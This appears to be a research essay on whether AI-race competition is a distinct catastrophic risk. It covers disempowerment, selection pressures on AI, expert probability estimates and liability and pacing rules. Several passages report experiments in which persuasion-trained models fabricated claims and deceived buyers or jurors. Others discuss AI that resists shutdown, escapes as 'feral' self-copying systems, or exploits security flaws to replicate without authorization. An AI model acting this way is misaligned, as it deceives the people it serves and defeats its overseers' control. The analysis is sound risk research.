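Unemployment alone is unlikely to be a global catastrophe. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the country recovered. People suffered badly, but they still voted, and employers eventually needed them again.

Dependence on a system becomes much more dangerous when people can neither manage without it nor change what it does. Most people in cities already depend on electricity and on farms they have never seen, but they can still vote out a government that neglects the power grid, and engineers know how to repair it.

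Absolute disempowerment could kill people if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. If a family's income doubled and entertainment became almost free, but food and energy cost five times as much, a family that used to spend 30 percent of its income on food and energy would now spend 75 percent. A family that used to spend half would need 125 percent of its income, so it could no longer afford the same amount. If governments could not or would not help, this could become a catastrophe by any ordinary definition.

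Relative disempowerment is harder to judge because it need not leave anyone hungry. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss of human potential, since people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar view of enfeeblement, even if society provides for everyone out of work. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might prefer such a world to the present one. An overview that lists it as a catastrophe should therefore explain that the harm is a permanent loss of control, so that readers don't assume mass deaths.

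### Which part belongs to the race

The four-step test sorts the outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment* into different categories. A government that uses obedient machines to repress its citizens is misusing AI, so this outcome fails at step (a) if the repression amounts to intended mass harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions weakening a society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. If that event is a software failure that stops food deliveries, the outcome fails at step (c), and dependence on AI counts as an amplifier of an accident.

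If obedient AI systems gradually buy up the land and energy that people need, the economy can pass the first three steps, but only under the narrow definition of misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues apply "alignment" to whole economies and states as well as AI systems, so by their definition such an economy is misaligned.

Step (d) depends partly on whether competition would keep people dependent on AI they first adopted for convenience. In the ten-firm example, a firm that rehired the worker would give up its $40,000 saving and regain only $6,000 in sales. Its decision would leave the ten firms together $20,000 better off, but the firm itself would lose $34,000.

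A government could break this deadlock with a tax or a rule that applied to all ten, so the race between companies leaves little residual race risk as long as governments are able and willing to act. However, *The AI Layoff Trap* warns that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad. A government that feared losing its companies, or falling behind a rival militarily, might not restrain those companies until it relied on AI too heavily to intervene. Most of the residual race risk on the corporate route may therefore come from competition between states.

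## Judging the claim that competition selects for harmful AI

The AI systems in the ten-firm example do what their owners want. Competition might also change the systems, because companies keep and copy whatever AI succeeds, and AI that deceives people or resists control may succeed more often. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes this argument at length, and the overview includes a shorter version in its race category. If the argument is right, dangerous AI could become common without any company setting out to build it.

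### How selection could produce selfish AI

Like the overview, Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and different rates of spread. None of these requires genes, and AI development appears to meet all three. Hendrycks compares the process to the history of web browsers, in which Google's Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

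The three conditions don't determine which traits will spread, so the argument needs two more steps. The first is that competition will override what developers would prefer to build. Hendrycks thinks this has already begun. People could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers have since switched to neural networks, which are more capable but much harder to understand.

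The second step in the argument is that selection usually favors selfishness. Suppose a company runs two AI systems. One is easy to switch off, but switching off the other would disrupt the many daily operations that depend on it. The company is more likely to drop the first, so systems like the second become more common, even if neither has any desire to survive. A system that only appears useful can spread in the same way if customers can't tell it from one that is useful.

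Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, to describe any behavior that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. A translation program that does exactly what its owner asks could therefore be selfish because a translator lost work. Competition clearly favors selfish AI in this weak sense, since companies buy software that replaces labor. But that is not evidence that competition favors AI that lies to its owners or seeks power, which is the more alarming claim.

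### Breeding or wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and have often chosen obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones. Such selection can produce the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks relies on a definition that covers both breeding and wild evolution, then draws a conclusion that holds only for wild evolution.

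The important difference is who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. If AI systems began copying themselves without human control, they would be "feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger. They also acknowledge that breeding does not guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

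One reply is that breeders who have to sell their animals can't choose freely. Similarly, if customers want the most capable AI and don't ask how it gets results, a cautious developer loses business to a less cautious one. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition. An airline that neglects safety can lose customers and face lawsuits. Legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy after the 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures.

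These examples show that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous, but Boudry and Friederich partly credit regulation and liability laws. Airline passengers also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because a crash could kill them. A retailer whose sales software misleads shoppers may not notice any harm, and may earn more. Markets are therefore more likely to select for safety when an unsafe product hurts the person who chose it.

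Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two biologists and an AI researcher, raise another problem in *Reply to Boudry*. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In an earlier paper, they also objected that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. Users, hobbyists and rival companies can all copy and modify a model with openly available weights, and some of them will select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters.

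In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that thousands of farmers, who wanted different things, bred crops without a central plan. He therefore thinks a market with many breeders is less likely to settle on a single dangerous type. He adds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by visible traits, without understanding their genes. This is true, but a misjudged dog endangers only the people near it, while a company may run millions of copies of a misjudged model.

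Boudry also argues that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire for control, since chess programs far surpass grandmasters but remain easy to manage. The comparison is weak because chess programs can only choose moves. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves to other computers without authorization. They accept that evolution did not cause this behavior, but such copying would make feral evolution possible.

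Much of the dispute is over whether a market counts as breeding or as wild evolution, but the answer doesn't settle whether the results are harmful. Boudry himself mentions that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes the harm to human greed rather than blind evolution, but smokers got cancer whichever was the cause. A more useful question is which traits succeed when developers train AI to win customers.

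### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this claim with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 real products, candidates or stories for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

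A model wrote two versions of each message, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all the characters. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the characters preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the characters thought of each version.

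The table shows the results for text feedback. The first row for each task gives the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. The other rows give the share of messages with harmful content before and after training, as graded by GPT-4o.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Contests won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
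| | Misleading pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections** | Contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| | Invented figures | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media** | Contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| | Invented figures | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented figures after training.

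El and Zou's abstract makes the effects sound larger. It reports a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. It also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is a gain in contests won, since each simulated shopper had to buy one of two products and total sales could not rise. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

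The evidence on deceptive marketing is particularly thin. GPT-4o graded Llama's pitches three times, and in two rounds it found the same rate of misleading pitches before and after training. The whole 14 percent rise comes from the remaining round. Qwen's increase in invented figures on social media is much more convincing, because all three rounds gave nearly the same result.

The definitions of harm are also broad. El and Zou counted any number that didn't appear in the source as disinformation. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Populist language included phrases such as "fight for the people", which honest politicians use too. The clearest deception was a pitch that described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

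Some of the results depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more contests. On average, misleading pitches rose by 18 percent and populist language by 19 percent. But invented figures in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6 percent. Invented figures on social media rose by an average of 9 percent, compared with 71 percent when the characters had life stories.

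El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent, which is close to the simulated result. So the training made the descriptions more appealing to real people, but the test doesn't show that false claims were the reason, and no participant had to use a product they chose. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize false claims and penalize them.

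### Later experiments

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test. The researchers trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another language model as the juror. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify than in a sales pitch. The training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for increasing the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt.

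The training worked, but it made the models much less honest. Against a juror who started with only a 10 percent belief in guilt, they went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. They also fabricated more on different tasks, selling houses and giving nutrition advice. Logical arguments were associated with greater persuasion too, but the reward did not distinguish good arguments from invented facts.

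The effect could be weaker with human jurors, and the same model both played the juror and identified the fabrications. Still, the increase is much larger than most in *Moloch's Bargain*. Wei and colleagues could reduce the problem by combining guidance on honest persuasion, examples of it and penalties for misconduct. A company would have a reason to skip the penalties if they made its model less persuasive.

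Neither experiment varied the amount of competition. El and Zou's models competed against their own alternative drafts, and Wei and colleagues' prosecutor faced no defense lawyer. A monopoly that wanted to sell more could train its AI in the same way. The experiments therefore show that training for approval or persuasion can make AI less honest, but not how much competition adds to the incentive to train it that way.

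*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to testing rivalry. Its simulated sellers faced higher platform fees, debt or a price war. When buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations, deception was about equally common under all three pressures. Adding warranties nearly eliminated deception under higher fees or debt, but not in a price war. This is some evidence that a safeguard that works under other kinds of financial pressure can fail under rivalry.

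In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against one another for contracts and revised their own instructions as they went. According to Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues' summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. However, the agents already deceived in most of their bids before they could revise their instructions, so competition strengthened an existing tendency.

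Pilgrim and colleagues ran a more direct test of natural selection. They put 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with slightly different written instructions, into a market for answers to arithmetic problems. When an agent ran out of money, a new one took its place, using an altered version of a successful agent's instructions. The agents received no feedback and did not know the market's rules, so they could not plan around those rules.

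In one market, wrong answers carried a heavy fine, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the other, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that started with 1,000 units and wrote 310 tokens per answer would lose 210 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. Selection therefore favored agents that wrote short answers. These agents reasoned less, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, even though wrong answers earned no more than correct ones.

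This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce a bad trait nobody chose. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because changing the rules produced the opposite result. A real customer would probably stop paying for answers that are wrong nine times in ten, so the danger is greatest for flaws that customers can't see. Bad arithmetic is also very different from seeking power, and none of these experiments produced an AI that tried to escape control.

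### Misalignment with an explanation

Suppose a stronger version of this process caused a catastrophe. A company trains an AI to win contracts, the AI learns to deceive people and gather resources, and eventually nobody can stop it. This disaster fails step (b) of the test for a separate cause because the system no longer does what its operator wants. It belongs under misalignment, and competition explains how the system became misaligned.

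The overview's rogue AI category already covers the traits that Hendrycks expects selection to favor. Anyone who estimates the risk from rogue AI and then adds the risk from AI shaped by selection under the AI race category will count some of the same catastrophes twice.

Some of the AI that Hendrycks calls selfish belongs in other risk categories. If a company tells its AI to break the law without getting caught and the AI obeys, the company is at fault, and the case is closer to misuse. An obedient AI that displaces workers could contribute to gradual disempowerment. That can leave some risk from the race, but it doesn't require AI to evolve harmful aims.

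Fabrications are harder to classify when a model can't identify them. Wei and colleagues found that their models became worse at identifying invented claims as training went on. Under a narrow definition of misalignment, which requires an AI to act knowingly against its developer's intent, harm from a fabrication the model couldn't identify would count as an accident. That harm still wouldn't need a separate entry under the AI race.

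Hendrycks still has a good reason to emphasize competition. Like Critch, he thinks making one company's AI safe would achieve little, because the company would lose customers to systems with fewer ethical constraints. But this only makes competition a more important amplifier, because the systems that replaced the safe ones would still have to be misaligned, or follow harmful orders, to cause a catastrophe.

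Feral AI might seem to deserve its own category, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, interpret Müller and colleagues as arguing for one. Attempts to delete feral AI systems could leave behind the copies that were best at hiding, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. But the competitors here are AI systems, not companies or states. Although a hurried company might have let the first one escape, the systems could then keep evolving even if every AI company shut down.

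## Estimating probabilities without counting competition twice

In the survey behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from "competitive dynamics" by 2030 at 16.6 percent. An overview that gives a probability for each of its risks could use this figure for the AI race, but much of the harm behind the figure may already be counted under other risks.

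### What the experts estimated

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The list of risks consisted of the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks beyond their existing practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but the survey did not specify which.

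| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The mitigations behind the fall from 16.6 to 7 percent could include better security, safer models and new laws, and different experts may have imagined different combinations. The fall is therefore not an estimate of what would happen if only the race eased.

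The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would a financial loss of $100 billion or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold for deaths is a hundred times as high. One expert objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. Another, who apparently spread the $100 billion over five years, wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already did far more than $20 billion of damage a year.

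Someone compiling a list of threats to humanity therefore can't copy these percentages. Estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, and at least one of those tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths. The gap is partly due to the definition and partly to who answered. The researchers acknowledge that specialists in a risk may be especially worried about it, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

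The experts rated only their own fields, so the three figures in the table come from three partly overlapping groups, which makes the figures harder to compare. If every catastrophe caused by a race would involve an AI with dangerous capabilities, then no one who believed this could consistently think a race catastrophe more likely than a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. But specialists in competition could give an average of 25 percent and specialists in capabilities an average of 15 percent without any expert contradicting themselves.

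### One catastrophe under three headings

The survey used the repository's definition of competitive dynamics, which centers on the release of unsafe systems. The other entries cover the ways an unsafe system could do harm. The definition of dangerous capabilities alone includes mass harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and failures in the system. If a company released a model too early and terrorists used it to make a pathogen, the disaster would fit all three rows of the table.

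The study is inconsistent about this overlap. A supplement describes the 24 risks as designed to be mutually exclusive, which the researchers considered important because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. But a footnote says, correctly given the definitions, that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice, and that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

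The experts' written comments suggest that they handled the overlap differently. One based their rating of competitive dynamics partly on a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, because competition encourages companies to build chatbots that keep people talking. Another gave "governance failure" a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it causes racing and unsafe deployment, which lead to dangerous systems. By this reasoning, the same disaster could count under governance failure, competitive dynamics and whatever the system did.

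Other experts tried not to count harm that belonged elsewhere in the list. One gave a lack of transparency only a small chance of doing harm, since other entries better captured its consequences. Another called interactions among AI systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. Because the experts followed different rules, the average of their answers has no clear meaning. The 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics could include almost none or a good deal of the residual race risk, which is the part that needs no misuse, misalignment or accident.

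### What the three figures add up to

Combining the figures into one probability requires an assumption about how often the catastrophes coincide. The researchers did not assess any joint probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The calculations below therefore only illustrate how much the assumption matters.

| Assumption | Calculation for business as usual | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
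|---|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same five years | 16.6 + 21.5 + 21.0 | 59.1% | 31% |
| They are independent | 1 − (0.834 × 0.785 × 0.790) | 48.3% | 28% |
| The less likely two happen only when the most likely one does | The largest figure | 21.5% | 12% |

The total under business as usual ranges from 21.5 to 59.1 percent even though the three estimates stay the same.

Treating the categories as independent accounts for the chance that two unrelated catastrophes, such as a cyberattack and a laboratory accident, happen in the same five years, but it does not correct for counting one pathogen as both a weapons catastrophe and a race catastrophe. Those two entries would always occur together because they describe the same event.

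Adding the figures doesn't work for the full list. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5 percent, so the sum is more than 210 percent, while the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 100 percent. Treating the risks as independent instead gives at least an 89 percent chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030, but the researchers warn against drawing that kind of conclusion from their results.

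The danger is still large after allowing for the overlap. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web summary, notes that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Under business as usual, even the lowest total for the three risks is more than twice that. But a government that wants to know how much a slower race would reduce the danger needs a different kind of estimate.

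### A case with invented numbers

Suppose an overview covers misuse, rogue AI and residual race risk. Its compiler estimates the chance of each catastrophe twice, once for a world with an AI race and once for the same world without one. The compiler assumes the three catastrophes are independent.

| What finally causes the catastrophe | With a race | Without a race | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6% | 3% | 3 points |
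| Rogue AI | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| Competition alone (residual race risk) | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| **At least one of these** | **17.1%** | **6.9%** | **10.2 points** |

With a race, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 82.9 percent, which leaves a 17.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Without a race, the chance of avoiding misuse and rogue AI is 0.97 × 0.96, or 93.1 percent, which leaves 6.9 percent. The race therefore accounts for 10.2 percentage points. The reductions in the separate rows add up to 11 points, slightly more than the reduction in the total, because preventing one catastrophe doesn't change the total if another happens anyway.

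The total risk is 17.1 percent, and the race accounts for 10.2 points of it. Listing the race as a separate risk of 10.2 percent, beside 6 percent for misuse and 10 percent for rogue AI, brings the sum to 26.2 percent. Nearly all of the 9.1-point error comes from double-counting misuse and rogue AI catastrophes that the race made more likely. The other 0.6 points come from adding the probabilities for misuse and rogue AI instead of combining them properly.

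The row for risk from competition alone raises the total by 1.7 points, from 15.4 to 17.1 percent. If that residual risk were zero, the race would still account for 8.5 points, all of them already included in the rows for misuse and rogue AI. Even if the race is responsible for much of the danger, adding its full contribution to the total would therefore count those points twice.

It is also doubtful that misuse and rogue AI are independent, because the same race raises the chances of both, but this matters very little with probabilities this small. Suppose the compiler gives a race a 50 percent chance. The right total is the average of 17.1 and 6.9, which is 12.0 percent. If the compiler instead averaged each row and treated the results as independent, the total would be 12.1 percent. That error of a tenth of a point is much smaller than the nine-point error caused by listing the race as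 a separate 10.2 percent.

### Shares of blame can exceed 100 percent

The compiler can also express each cause as a share of the total risk. The race accounts for 10.2 of the 17.1 percentage points, or 60 percent. Preventing all rogue AI catastrophes would lower the total from 17.1 to 7.9 percent, so rogue AI accounts for 54 percent. By the same method, misuse accounts for 31 percent. All three shares are correct, even though they add up to 145 percent.

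Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long dealt with the same puzzle. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates it with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The number of cases per 100,000 people each year is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both.

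If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, they would have had three cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for nine cases, or 75 percent. If they had never drunk alcohol, they would have had four, so alcohol accounts for eight, or 67 percent. The simplest explanation is that one of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, three needed only smoking, two needed only alcohol and six needed both. Removing either cause would have prevented those six, so they count towards both shares, which is why nine and eight add up to more than 12.

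The same logic applies to a stolen AI model that terrorists use in an attack. If the theft would not have happened without the race, and the attack would not have happened without the terrorists, the race and the terrorists each account for 100 percent of the deaths. The two causes don't have to act at the same time. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a person who smokes from 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45 to 65 and gets lung cancer because of both. Similarly, a company could skimp on security years before anyone used the stolen model.

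Experts sometimes publish shares that look as if they should add up to 100 percent, even when they know the shares overlap. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger 2017) gives the example of a famous 1981 table by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, which attributed American cancer deaths to tobacco, diet, infection and other factors. The best estimates came to 97 percent. Doll and Peto warned that one cancer could have several causes and hoped that nobody would add the figures together, but people did. Peto's updated table in 1985 gave the total as "200 or more" percent.

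Forcing shares to add up to 100 percent can also hide a cause. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that exposures at work might cause as much as 40 percent of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already explained most cases, so workplace exposures couldn't account for that many. Rothman and Greenland call this reasoning fallacious, because a worker's cancer may need both asbestos and cigarettes. In the invented case, it would be equally wrong to argue that because misuse and rogue AI account for 85 percent of the risk, the race can account for no more than 15 percent.

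Not everyone likes shares that exceed 100 percent. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* mentions a debate over whether to allow them. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a method that makes the contributions add up to exactly 100 percent by giving each combination of causes its own class. An AI overview could do something similar by splitting its rows:

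- misuse that would happen without a race: 3%
- misuse that happens because of the race: 3%
- rogue AI that would happen without a race: 4%
- rogue AI that happens because of the race: 6%
- competition alone: 2%

No catastrophe appears twice in this list, so a compiler can combine the figures. The compiler can get the total right without deciding whether the race or the people who misuse AI are to blame for the catastrophes on the second line.

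Researchers often combine shares by multiplying the fractions of risk that would remain after removing each cause, then subtracting the product from 1. For smoking and alcohol, this gives 1 − (0.25 × 0.33), or 92 percent, which is correct because removing both causes would prevent 11 of the 12 cases. For misuse, rogue AI and the race, it gives 87 percent, although removing all three would leave no risk in the invented case. The shortcut fails there because the race creates risk through the other two. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* advises particular care with this kind of relationship, which statisticians call mediation.

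### A rule for recording the race

Anyone compiling risk estimates can avoid these mistakes by totaling the risks by final mechanism and reporting separately how much each total falls if competition eases. The final mechanism is whatever directly causes the harm, such as terrorists with a pathogen, an AI that nobody can control, or a faulty sensor. Competition gets its own row only for catastrophes that no other row covers. The table for the invented case has this form, with the race's full effect in the last column.

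Public health researchers record malnutrition in much the same way. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, looks at children who are too short or too thin. Poor growth does not directly cause infections or deaths, but it makes diarrhea, malaria, measles and lung infections more dangerous. The researchers therefore estimate how much of the harm from each disease would disappear if children grew normally, rather than adding poor growth to the list as another disease.

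The second half of the rule is as important as the first. Wang (2026) warns in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* that when people use only the totals for each disease, they overlook causes further back, such as poverty, and fund laboratory research instead of public health. Similarly, readers of an AI overview with rows for misuse and rogue AI but no column for competition might fund better filters and alignment research and never consider slowing the race. In the invented case, slowing it could remove more risk than eliminating rogue AI.

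Some catastrophes have more than one possible final mechanism. For example, a rogue AI might persuade criminals to release a pathogen. The compiler can count this under rogue AI or misuse, as long as they count it only once and classify similar cases the same way. The choice changes the figures for the two rows but not the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

The compiler also has to define "eases". A world with no race is a useful limiting case, but no government can choose it. An agreement that halved the race's effect on every row would lower the total from 17.1 to 12.1 percent. The column could even contain an increase, because in Gan's model slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely if researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time.

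Estimates of risk in a world without a race are bound to be rough, which is another reason to keep them out of the total. Suppose the compiler is unsure whether the chance of a rogue AI catastrophe without a race is 2 percent or 8 percent. The race might then account for 12.2 percentage points or only 6.3. The total with a race is 17.1 percent either way, so someone who distrusts the comparison can still use the total.

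No calculation can convert the existing Delphi results into this form, because the experts never separated the final mechanisms from the causes behind them. A new survey could ask each expert for three things:

1. the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by a certain date
2. the chance of a catastrophe from each final mechanism, with every catastrophe assigned to only one
3. the same estimates for a world in which companies and states stop racing but nothing else changes

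The first answer would give a total without assuming anything about overlap, and the difference between the second and third would show how much the race adds to each risk. The same people would have to answer all three questions, even those outside their specialties, or the survey would again mix the views of different groups. Experts would probably find the third question hardest. Ending the race would change how fast AI improves and how much companies spend on safety, so the survey's designers would have to specify which of these changes count as part of easing competition.

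## Choosing measures against competition between companies

A measure affects competition between companies if it changes what a company gains by moving before its rivals, or what it expects them to do. A filter that blocks requests for help with a bioweapon makes misuse harder, but the company that installs it has as much reason as before to release its next model first. A law that requires every developer to pass the same tests does affect competition, because no developer can get ahead by skipping them.

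The 2023 overview makes six suggestions for dealing with the AI race, and only some of them pass this test.

| Suggestion | Does it act on competition between companies? |
|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Yes, if it binds every developer |
| Documenting training data | Barely. It helps outsiders find faults, but being first pays as well as before |
| Human oversight of AI decisions | Only as a common rule. A company that keeps people in charge by itself may lose business to faster rivals |
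| AI for cyberdefense | No. It blocks attacks whatever their cause |
| International coordination | Indirectly. It mainly concerns competition between states |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | Yes. It reduces the private profit from winning |

The overview also proposes making developers legally liable for harm, but as a remedy for malicious use. Liability also belongs among the measures against competition, because it can make hurrying less profitable.

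### Rules that bind every developer

RAND's game shows how strong a common rule has to be. In the earlier example, each side gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if both accelerate, while one that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves the other with 3. Suppose the two sides are companies, and a regulator fines any company that accelerates. With a fine of 1.5, a company that accelerates alone gets 5.5 instead of the 6 it would get by holding back, so it holds back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it accelerates too, because it gets 3.5 after the fine and would get 3 by holding back. A fine of more than 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

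A weak rule leaves companies unsure what their competitors will do. A strong rule needs tests that measure the right dangers and a regulator that can detect violations. It also has to cover AI that companies use internally, or they will keep racing without releasing anything.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five elements for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

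- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train, or to use internally, a new frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time)
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, with a government power to block dangerous models
- outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee
- a "speed limit" to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

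The blocking power and the limits would reduce what a company gains by hurrying. The evaluators would give each company more reason to believe that its rivals were obeying the rules. But the last element is still vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. Leicht says this lets opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits it may not bring.

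The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and temporarily halt advanced AI development. A ban that worked would remove the prize companies are racing for, but it would depend on defining those traits well. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill covers systems already in use.

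Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has also made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but one political scientist told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Another expert thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

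### Making companies pay for harm

Suppose a company would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model before it finishes testing, and the early release adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $300 billion. The expected harm is $3 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth only $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $0.5 billion and it still profits by releasing early.

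Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. It may also do little to restrain companies that have fallen behind, because they have the most reason to take risks and often the least money to lose. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large accidents, because an insurer would charge careless companies more, but a victim would still have to prove which company's model caused the damage.

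Amodei wants new rules to leave existing liability in place, so that a company could follow every rule and still have to pay if it was careless. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with this and with Amodei's view that liability can't ensure safety by itself.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also promise to hold back if others do. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, contrasts this with the 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident the others would follow.

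Verification matters because each company is tempted to cheat. In the game without a fine, suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and a company that catches its rival cheating accelerates as well. The cheating company gets 7 a year until its rival finds out and 5 a year afterwards. It would get 6 by keeping its promise, so it gains from cheating only if it stays undetected for more than half the year. Evaluators who would notice within a month could make the promise credible even though neither company trusts the other.

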